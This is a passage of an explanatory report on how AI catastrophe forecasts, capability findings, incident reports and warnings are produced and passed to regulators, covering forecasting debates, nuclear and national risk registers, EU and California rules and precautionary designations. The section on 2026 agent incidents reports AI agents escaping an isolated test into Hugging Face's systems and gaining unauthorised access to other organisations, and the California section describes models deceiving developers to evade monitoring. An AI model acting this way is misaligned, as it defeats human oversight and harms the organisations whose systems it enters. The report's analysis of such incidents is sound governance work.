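The usual remedy is a conditional forecast, such as "20% if defences stay as they are, 4% if utilities adopt these measures". A commenter on an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that this is harder for AI than for asteroids or climate change. Forecasters can calculate the natural risk from asteroids by leaving out human action, and they can describe a world without efforts to cut emissions. A world without AI safety work makes little sense, the commenter argued, because companies try to make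 their products controllable in any case. A forecaster can still name one measure and compare the risk with and without it, so the commenter went too far in concluding that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless. But only one of the two conditions will occur, so nobody will be able to test the other half of the forecast.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They do not object to such forecasts as research or as a guide for private companies. But they argue that a government has to justify its policies to the people those policies disadvantage, such as companies that would benefit from openly released AI models. An expert estimate of 10% does not provide that justification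 unless the experts can explain the figure.

Past experience may be less useful for forecasting extinction by AI than for forecasting car accidents. Car insurers can use the accident records of similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by perhaps 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

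A well-tested theory could take the place of experience. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the rate of impacts larger than any on record. They can also use physics to roughly estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory exists for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it.

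Without either, forecasters have only their judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Few participants changed their minds, although they had months to persuade one another and a financial incentive to do so.

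Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can show which forecasters to trust. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

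These numbers depend heavily on the set-up. The two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred concerns an event rarer than 1%. A test confined to rare events would need far fewer questions. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events that are really one-in-a-million, almost certainly none will happen. If the 1% forecasts were accurate, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none. The main obstacle is finding 300 events that resemble extinction by AI, which is the reference class problem again.

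Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus and had previously worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, replied to the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that people who refuse to give probabilities still make claims about the future, only in vaguer words. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor consider policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers will take "negligible" to mean very different things.

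People can also use numbers to state in advance what would change their minds. In Hickman's example, a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, the sceptic raises the estimate to one in a thousand. Hickman calls this a tenfold increase, but it is a thousandfold increase, and it is inconsistent with the sceptic's original estimates. Of 100 million possible futures, 1 million would contain the attack and 100 the catastrophe. Even if all 100 catastrophes followed an attack, the risk after an attack would be only one in 10,000. The error gives some support to Hickman's case for using numbers, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said "negligible" before the attack and "worrying" after it.

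Her best evidence that forecasters can handle unusual events is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is impressive, but the forecasters had fresh news every day and learned the answer within weeks, so their success does not tell us much about estimates for 2100.

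Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a panel's median is not a measured rate, and that a government should not use it in a cost-benefit calculation as if it came from USGS. How much this matters depends on the policy. Under the cost-loss rule, a measure that is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1% is justified whether the risk is 0.25% or 12%. But if a measure is worthwhile only when the risk is at least 2%, the decision depends on which expert the government believes. This is the case for many of the costly restrictions that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.

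Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including very low ones. Another commenter asked why the policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high, which seems a fair condition. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, a claim they promised to defend in a later essay. That claim compares two probabilities that also lack a reference class. Hickman is right that leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the judgement. Both sides accept that forecasts of nearer milestones can be useful, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that success in forecasting milestones would carry over to forecasting extinction.

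### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

A different response is to report how much of the forecast is ignorance, as Andrew Lohn recommends in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Lohn borrows two measures from the mathematical theory of evidence. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. *Plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

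He explains belief and plausibility with a six-sided die of which an observer has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. The observer knows of one star among six sides, so the belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides can have a star, so the plausibility is 4/6. If the observer assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.

Lohn writes such a state of knowledge as a triplet of numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is the first plus the third. To get a probability, he sets ignorance aside and divides the first number by the sum of the first two. He shows that two very different triplets both give a 25% probability of an AI catastrophe.

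| | Certainty for | Certainty against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Catastrophe, no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Catastrophe, almost total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert with the second triplet understands the danger as well as a gambler understands a fair die. An expert with the third knows almost nothing about it and has slightly more evidence against a catastrophe than for it. If both say "25%", a minister can't tell which expert knows more, as with the two observers in the earlier dice example.

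The triplets can also show what a disagreement is about. Lohn uses the example of the concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, and gives their estimates as 25% and 0.1%. Both groups could have a belief of 0.0005. The sceptics would reach 0.1% if their certainty against a catastrophe were 0.4995, and the concerned group would reach 25% if theirs were 0.0015. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe. Nobody asked the two groups for triplets, so this is only a possibility, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest different levels of belief.

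The calculations depend on choices that are hard to justify. They set ignorance aside to get a probability, but splitting it evenly between the two outcomes is just as defensible. That would raise the die's probability from 33% to 42% and the ignorant expert's from 25% to almost 50%.

Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's triplet is ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives a belief of 4.2%, and another gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. The first rule's result is lower than either expert's figure because it treats both figures as independent evidence against a catastrophe. That rule matches ordinary probability theory only if the experts started from even odds.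 If both had started from 1% and independently found evidence that raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, the combined probability would be about 81%. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests a form of averaging that gives a result between their two estimates.

Lohn concedes that the rules can give strange and varied results and that no single rule is always best. He also accepts that belief and plausibility, like probabilities, are attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that experts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. His aim is clearer communication, but the brief includes no tests with readers. Many people would take "plausibility 99.7%" to mean that a catastrophe is almost certain, the opposite of the mistake people made with the "uncertain" places on aftershock maps. A decision-maker with a threshold of 2% also could not tell from these numbers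 whether the risk exceeds it, because 2% lies between a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%.

Lohn advises officials to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This advice is the most useful part of the proposal, and it requires no calculation.

### Models that nobody can check

Lohn also worked on the workshop report, in which the hardest open problem is validating the models. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened, and that near misses, which might serve as substitutes, are poorly documented. Waiting for enough catastrophes to check the models would defeat their purpose.

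Some parts of a model are easier to check than the whole. If modellers assume that AI doubles a novice hacker's chance of completing one step of an attack, researchers can test novices on that step with and without AI and compare their success rates. Modellers can also vary an uncertain input to see whether the answer changes much. It is reassuring if the answer stays about the same, but the model may still be wrong.

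Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. The resulting error can be large. Suppose that an attack has nine steps and that AI is equally likely to be weak at hacking, with a 60% chance of success at each step, or strong, with a 90% chance. Averaging each step separately gives 75% per step and a 7.5% chance that the whole attack succeeds. But an AI that is strong at one step is strong at all of them, so the right method is to average the chances for the whole attack, 1% for a weak AI and 39% for a strong one, which gives 20%. Modelling these connections takes more data, because five inputs have ten pairs that might be related and ten inputs have 45.

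The risk models also cover only the scenarios somebody thought to include, so workshop participants suggested that many of these models give a lower bound on the total risk. A company can use a lower bound to help decide which defence to improve first, but not to show that a system is safe. SaferAI's researchers used AI models in place of scarce human experts, which adds another problem because the models making the estimates resemble the systems being assessed.

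Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If two models give different estimates of yearly damage but the same ranking of two safeguards, a government can act on the ranking. This seems to be the most realistic use of the models for now. But models with the same gaps can produce the same wrong result.

### Were the agent incidents of 2026 foreshocks?

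Between July and September 2026, AI laboratories disclosed a series of cases in which their agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had acted without authorisation. In the most serious one, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", its agents got out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) writes that the immediate consequences were limited, but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

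Seismologists got their 5% chance of a larger earthquake within a week by counting how often a larger one followed across many past earthquakes. To produce a similar figure for AI agents, researchers would need to define what counts as an incident and as a worse event, choose a follow-up period, and then count both. Nobody has done this, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as "nascent". It notes that studying trends across many incidents requires a common classification and reporting system.

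The incident counts published so far depend heavily on how an incident is defined. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and initially found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. That is about one run in 47,000, and laboratories rarely say how many runs they searched. By late September, the news site Axios was reporting tens of thousands of security incidents across several companies, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm, according to *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026). The count rose because the companies looked harder and counted more kinds of event, much as a region records more small earthquakes after it installs better instruments, and not because agents became thousands of times more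 dangerous in two months.

No catastrophe has followed any of these incidents, but that is hard to interpret too. If only three comparable incidents had occurred, then even a 63% chance of something worse after each would leave a 5% chance of seeing nothing worse. If 20,000 independent incidents had occurred, a chance of about 0.015% after each would leave the same 5%. The true chance per incident could be anywhere between those two figures, or lower. The incidents are also not independent, since hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face episode. Something worse may also still follow from them.

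The incidents can still change a long-term forecast. By Bayes' rule, an incident raises the probability of a catastrophe by this factor:

probability gain = P(incident, if a catastrophe is coming) / P(incident)

The numerator can't exceed one, so the gain is at most 1/P(incident). Someone who had thought an incident like July's was 80% likely in 2026 should raise their estimate by at most a quarter, while someone who had thought it 5% likely could raise theirs up to twentyfold. The gain would be smaller if such incidents are also common in futures that turn out well. There is some reason to expect this, because most of the incidents occurred in deliberately difficult hacking tests, sometimes with the usual safeguards reduced, as Sharma notes.

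The incidents are evidence about the underlying risk. They show that current agents can get around their limits and cooperate in ways their developers did not intend, which some people had doubted. They provide much less information about when the next incident will happen or how severe it will be.

Several public statements about the incidents are easy to mistake for short-term forecasts. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, helped investigate the Hugging Face episode and, according to NPR, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was describing how much of the path the agents seemed to have covered, but a hurried reader could take it for a 50% chance of a takeover. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm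 of agents could be capable of taking over the internet. He was describing what may become possible and did not say how likely it was to happen. The CBS News headline *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* specifies neither an event nor a period, so no outcome could show it to be wrong.

People watching for precursors may also see them where there are none. When technical failures hit Microsoft, a bank, an airline and the US aviation regulator in November, the homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. According to IBTimes UK, investigations pointed instead to ordinary causes such as a router installation and a software bug. A catalogue of AI incidents that included these failures would have made AI look more dangerous than the evidence justified.

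Experts do not agree on what to count. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* also gives the definition used by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The July episode lasted days before OpenAI detected and stopped it. Whether it meets the panel's definition depends on how long humans must be unable to stop a system.

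For now, a laboratory that discovers such an incident has good reason to tighten its controls and review its long-term estimates, but it can't honestly announce a 5% chance of something worse this week. Better records would help, but they would go out of date faster than an earthquake catalogue. By the time researchers had followed enough incidents to calculate a rate, the laboratories would probably have replaced the agents and safeguards behind those incidents.

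## How do AI risk forecasts and incident warnings reach regulators?

A regulator who hears that an AI model is dangerous needs to know whether the statement is a forecast of harm, a warning that harm is close, or a report of an incident that has already happened. AI developers also produce a fourth kind of statement, the capability finding, which describes what a model managed to do in a test. Nuclear regulators and national risk planners faced similar problems long before AI developers did.

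### Accident frequencies in nuclear regulation

A reactor's core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per year that would seriously damage its fuel. Such accidents are too rare to count for each design, so analysts calculate the frequency from a model of the plant. They list the events that could start an accident and estimate the chance that each layer of protection fails. Suppose a plant loses outside power 0.04 times a year. Its backup generators fail in one of every 400 such losses, and operators fail to restore power in time in one of every ten of those cases. This sequence adds 0.04 × 0.0025 × 0.1, or one in 100,000 a year, to the core damage frequency, which is the total for all such sequences.

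The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a goal of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for the frequency of core damage. At a constant rate, a reactor that just meets this goal has a 0.4% chance of core damage in 40 years, and a fleet of 100 such reactors has a 26% chance of at least one accident in 30 years. Neither figure means that an accident is imminent. An inspector can use the frequency to compare two designs or find the weakest layer of protection, but needs other evidence, such as a falling water level, to order an immediate shutdown.

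The NRC's *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2000) describes the goals as broadly defining an acceptable level of radiological risk. An NRC policy paper restricts them to generic use and "not to make specific licensing decisions". But in 1996 the commission's advisory committee wanted to derive guidelines for individual plants from them. A fixed goal can also become too lax. Japanese utilities now report frequencies of between one in a million and one in 100,000 per reactor-year, so a limit of one in 10,000 would give them no reason to improve.

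Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), writing for the NRC, describe this kind of assessment as an analysis of system models that supports decisions. AI developers can't yet model their systems as well. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that developers lack a complete blueprint of a model's internal logic, so they can't work out from its parts how often a safeguard will fail. Most published work therefore measures capabilities, which Touzet and colleagues regard as sources of risk rather than risks. A capability score belongs at the start of the risk calculation, as a loss of power does in a nuclear assessment.

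In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer writes that industrial companies usually state risk per year and estimate how much will remain after their precautions. The engineer knew of no major AI laboratory that had published a concrete estimate of this remaining risk.

### The UK National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, covers the most serious risks to the country and is based on a classified assessment. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely ones. They then estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within a set period. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two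 years for malicious risks such as cyberattacks, because malicious threats can change much more quickly.

The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, written for the 2023 edition, says that the register's scenarios "are not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". The *National Risk Register 2025 edition* repeats the sentence, and UKHSA, the country's health security agency, used the same wording for its own risk assessment in June 2026. Warnings come from a separate service, Emergency Alerts, which sends messages to mobile phones when lives are in immediate danger and tells people what to do.

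Officials plot all the risks on one chart but assess them over different periods, so the scores aren't directly comparable. A score of 4 means a probability of 5–25%, and a score of 5 means more than 25%. A cyberattack with a 15% chance in two years scores 4. If officials assessed it over five years, as they do floods, it would have a 33% chance at a constant rate and would score 5. The government says the common scale allows "like-for-like comparison", but this is true only if readers account for the different periods.

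The register covers "acute" risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, but the government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, which does damage over many years. Asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI, Jarvis (2026) replied for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence* that the science and technology department's separate AI risk register covered them. The guide to the July edition describes how AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier but lists no new entry for loss of control.

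The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers AI, is explicitly "not about predicting the future". It uses scenarios on the grounds that probabilistic assessment is less effective for lasting, systemic problems. That approach makes sense for AI's gradual effects on fraud or jobs, but less sense for an AI agent escaping its developer's control, which would be a discrete event needing an emergency response.

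The rules for entry may also keep out unfamiliar risks. A government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) lists grounds for leaving a risk out of the classified assessment, including a chance below 1 in 100,000 over the next one to two years and too little evidence to assess it. A minister who finds no entry for a risk can't tell whether officials thought it negligible or lacked the evidence to judge it.

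### What developers must tell the EU

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) supplies most of the detail, and developers can sign it to show that they comply.

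The Code's safety and security chapter asks for one clear forecast, which is each developer's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The estimate is about the timing of capabilities and doesn't predict harm. Developers can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

Developers also estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk. The Code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers can give the estimate as a percentage range with a range of damages, or as a single word such as "moderate". An estimate of "moderate" with no event or period is not a forecast as this report uses the term, and outcomes could not show whether it was right.

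The developer puts its risk estimates and capability test results in a Model Report, which it normally sends to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. In the same report, the developer argues that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it has an interest in releasing the model. To keep the risk estimate distinct from the test results and the case for release, the AI Office could ask for it on a separate page that states the event, the period covered and the range of the estimate.

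Incident reports are easier to recognise. Under the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 to report a death and 15 to report the other harms. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. These reports help regulators investigate incidents and prevent similar ones, but a hospital can't rely on them for warning of an attack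 already spreading through other hospitals.

The EU AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

### California's definitions and deadlines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

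California's definition sets a threshold for harm but no probability or time period. A developer can therefore comply without making a forecast. A regulator also can't take one from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, because the experts' estimate of a 62% chance by 2050 applied to a much higher damage threshold and was not limited to the definition's three routes to harm.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using their models internally. The second duty matters because a model can do harm before the public has access to it.

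The law separately defines a "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

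The fourth situation requires evidence that the probability of a catastrophe has risen, but no actual harm, so a report of it resembles an advisory more than an incident report. An official who counts all four situations together could announce ten "critical safety incidents" in a year in which nobody was hurt. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which is not known to have injured anyone, could qualify only under the fourth situation, and only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

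The law also leaves "loss of control" undefined. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees by severity and persistence: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Regulators could use such a scale to distinguish an agent that ignores an instruction from one that nobody can stop.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If they discover that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. This 24-hour notice is the closest thing to a warning in either set of rules, but it goes only to an authority, which then has to decide whether to alert the public.

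### The US–China channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios reported the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

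The channel between the two governments might be most valuable for warning the other side about an AI agent that is still spreading, although its name suggests incident reports. The governments would then need to agree on what counts as an incident and how quickly to report one. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard classification of nuclear incidents spares countries from negotiating definitions during a crisis. Forecasts don't belong in this kind of channel, because an official responding to an urgent warning should not have to work out whether "20%" refers to tonight or to the next ten years.

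| Channel | What it carries | Type | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register | Chance of a worst-case scenario | Forecast, medium- or long-term | Updated from time to time |
| EU Code, timeline estimate | When a model will exceed the current top risk tier | Forecast of capability | In the developer's safety framework |
| EU Code, Model Report | Test results, risk estimates and the case for release | Mixed | Normally before release |
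| EU serious-incident report | Harm or a security breach | Incident report | 2 to 15 days |
| California risk summary | Assessment of catastrophic risk | Often a capability finding, because the law requires no probability | At release; for internal use, usually every three months |
| California critical safety incident | Harm, or deception that shows increased risk | Incident report or advisory | 15 days |
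| California imminent-danger notice | A risk of death or serious injury | Warning to an authority | 24 hours |
| US–China channel | AI incidents | Depends on the rules the governments agree | Depends on the same rules |

### Precautionary designations

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns levels such as "High" and "Critical" to dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and carry out tasks for users, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. A model met that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. The company applied the safeguards for the High level as a precaution.

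A precautionary designation is a decision to treat a model as having a dangerous capability because the developer can't rule it out. It differs from a capability finding, which requires evidence that the model has the capability, and from a forecast, which requires a probability of harm. A developer that "cannot rule out" a capability might put the chance of it at 2% or at 60%. A regulator who receives notice of a designation should ask which figure is closer.

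A laboratory trial later provided some evidence on the biology question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. The primary endpoint was completing the core workflow, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did.

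These percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. If AI made no difference, the chance that exactly four of the nine successful participants would come from the AI group is about 24%. If AI doubled a novice's chance of success, that chance is about 10%. The result is therefore about 2.5 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it doubled the chance of success. Someone who had considered these two possibilities equally likely should still give doubling a 29% chance. Reliably detecting an increase from 5% to 10% would take more than 400 people in each group.

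The secondary results were less reassuring. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In growing cells, for example, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. A later analysis of the pooled data estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

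The trial does not make OpenAI's designation a false alarm, because OpenAI had not predicted an attack or even claimed that the model had the capability. The trial also does not show that the precaution was unreasonable in July 2025, when the trial's results did not exist. It tested a range of laboratory skills with mid-2025 models in general, and did not test whether ChatGPT agent had crossed OpenAI's threshold.

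The result is still some evidence, and if larger trials also found no benefit to novices, OpenAI would have good reason to lower the designation for models of that generation. If a company never lowered a precautionary designation, whatever the evidence, regulators would have little reason to take its next one seriously.

A precautionary warning can also be followed by a formal designation, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, it designated Astra its first model at that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

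The August statement was a precaution, while the September designation placed the model at the Critical level outright. The controls OpenAI tightened in August would have been justified even if further tests had shown the model to be below that level. Neither statement gave the probability of a cyberattack, which also depends on who can use the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves.

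In both cases the same company judged the evidence, chose the precautions and stood to gain from the release. For earthquakes, ICEF recommended separating estimates from decisions. An AI regulator could do the same by having independent evaluators, rather than the developer, report how likely a model is to have the capability.

### Linking forecasts to action

In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because an official cannot tell from a bare 20% chance of harm whether a new rule would reduce it. They suggest reviewing plans when AI completes several-week software projects or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

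The trigger for a policy should depend on the type of policy. Safety measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. Help for displaced workers can wait for observable effects on jobs, provided governments build the programmes in advance. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

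A trigger is useful only if somebody outside the company can tell when AI has reached it. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratories, which have reasons to exaggerate their progress or keep it quiet, hold the best data on how far AI automates AI research. They also warn that if AI advances fast enough, the most important decisions may come before the evidence is available.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends relying less on probabilities when planning for AI crises. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the resulting plans did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha and colleagues propose starting from what a government would need to be able to do. If an AI model copied itself to rented computers, for instance, somebody would have to detect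 it, and an agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to get the computers shut down. Planners can check whether these capabilities exist without agreeing on how likely the event is.

Their method uses scenarios from four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class, they vary three features, such as whether the harm is intentional, to get eight combinations. For each government capability, they then ask whether it applies to a scenario, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. Finally, they rate its effectiveness and the harm it might do to others.

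In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Coordination within government and joint international action ranked highest under most of the decision rules they tried. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities. If a government had an independent 90% chance of being able to use each one, it would have only a 28% chance of being able to use all 12.

Mengesha and colleagues rightly describe these results as illustrative. Their approach also still requires some judgements about likelihood. Counting how many scenarios call for a capability gives each scenario equal weight, and a finance ministry deciding whether to spend £1 billion on AI emergencies or flood defences needs some idea of the probabilities. The approach works best for cheap, widely useful preparations, such as deciding which agency is in charge.

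Mengesha also proposes a registry in which AI laboratories, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file their response plans in advance. In each plan, the organisation would state what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it had committed. Organisations might have to post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. A public authority could use the registry to discover, before a crisis, that a laboratory's plan relies on a cloud company with no plan of its own. Companies may resist because a published trigger limits their freedom to decide later.

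### A sample note to a regulator

The note below and all its figures are invented. Different people sign the forecast and the request, so the regulator can reject the request without disputing the probability. The evidence has its own section because a striking test result can otherwise make a five-year forecast read like a warning. Nobody has tested this layout on regulators.

A regulator can receive long-term AI risk forecasts in writing and warnings of current or imminent attacks by phone. In a hypothetical note to an electricity regulator, marked as not a warning, an independent panel estimates a 5% chance of at least one AI-enabled cyberattack that cuts power to a million or more homes for at least 24 hours between the start of 2027 and the end of 2031. That is about 1% a year if the risk is constant. Panel members' estimates range from 1% to 12%, and the forecast assumes that operators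 keep their present defences. The true risk could be higher or lower, because no such attack has happened in the country and the panel has little to go on. The panel reports separately that a new AI model completed seven of the ten steps in a simulated grid attack in August 2026, up from four for the best model in March, but that it has no evidence anyone is planning a real one. In a section signed by its director of resilience, the energy department asks the regulator to require every network operator to install and rehearse a manual restart system by 30 June 2027, without asking operators to disconnect equipment or customers to change what they do. The measure would cost about £15 million in total and prevent about two in five of these outages, lowering the estimated chance to 3%. As each outage would cost about £5 billion, the measure is worth its cost if the five-year probability is above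 0.75%. The panel will review the forecast on 1 April 2027, or within two weeks if a model completes all ten steps or an operator reports an attack of this kind.

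## How can an AI risk forecast be worded for the public, and revised when its date passes?

Most of the public will see only a forecast's headline. Many people learned little about the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, beyond the year in its title. In the story, AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and within about a year they are superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In the ending the authors thought more likely, the systems kill almost everyone, but not until 2030.

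### What the year in the title meant

In AXRP's podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says the team saw 2027 as close to the modal year, the year in which they thought AI was most likely to automate human work. When they began writing in early 2024, it was also the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. His median had moved to 2028 by publication, but they kept the story's dates because moving them by a year or two would have meant a great deal of rewriting. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

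The most likely year in a forecast (the mode) can be years away from the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI will arrive in 2027, 15% for 2028, 12% for 2029 and 8% for 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total passes 50%. The forecaster can truthfully name either, so a reporter who hears "2027" one year and "2030" the next may announce a three-year delay even though the forecast has not changed.

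*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) objects to how newspapers covered the group's new forecasting model in January 2026. The Guardian, The Independent and others compared the old modal year with the new model's central result. Some articles also implied that the forecasters had been confident about 2027, and some presented a result based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view.

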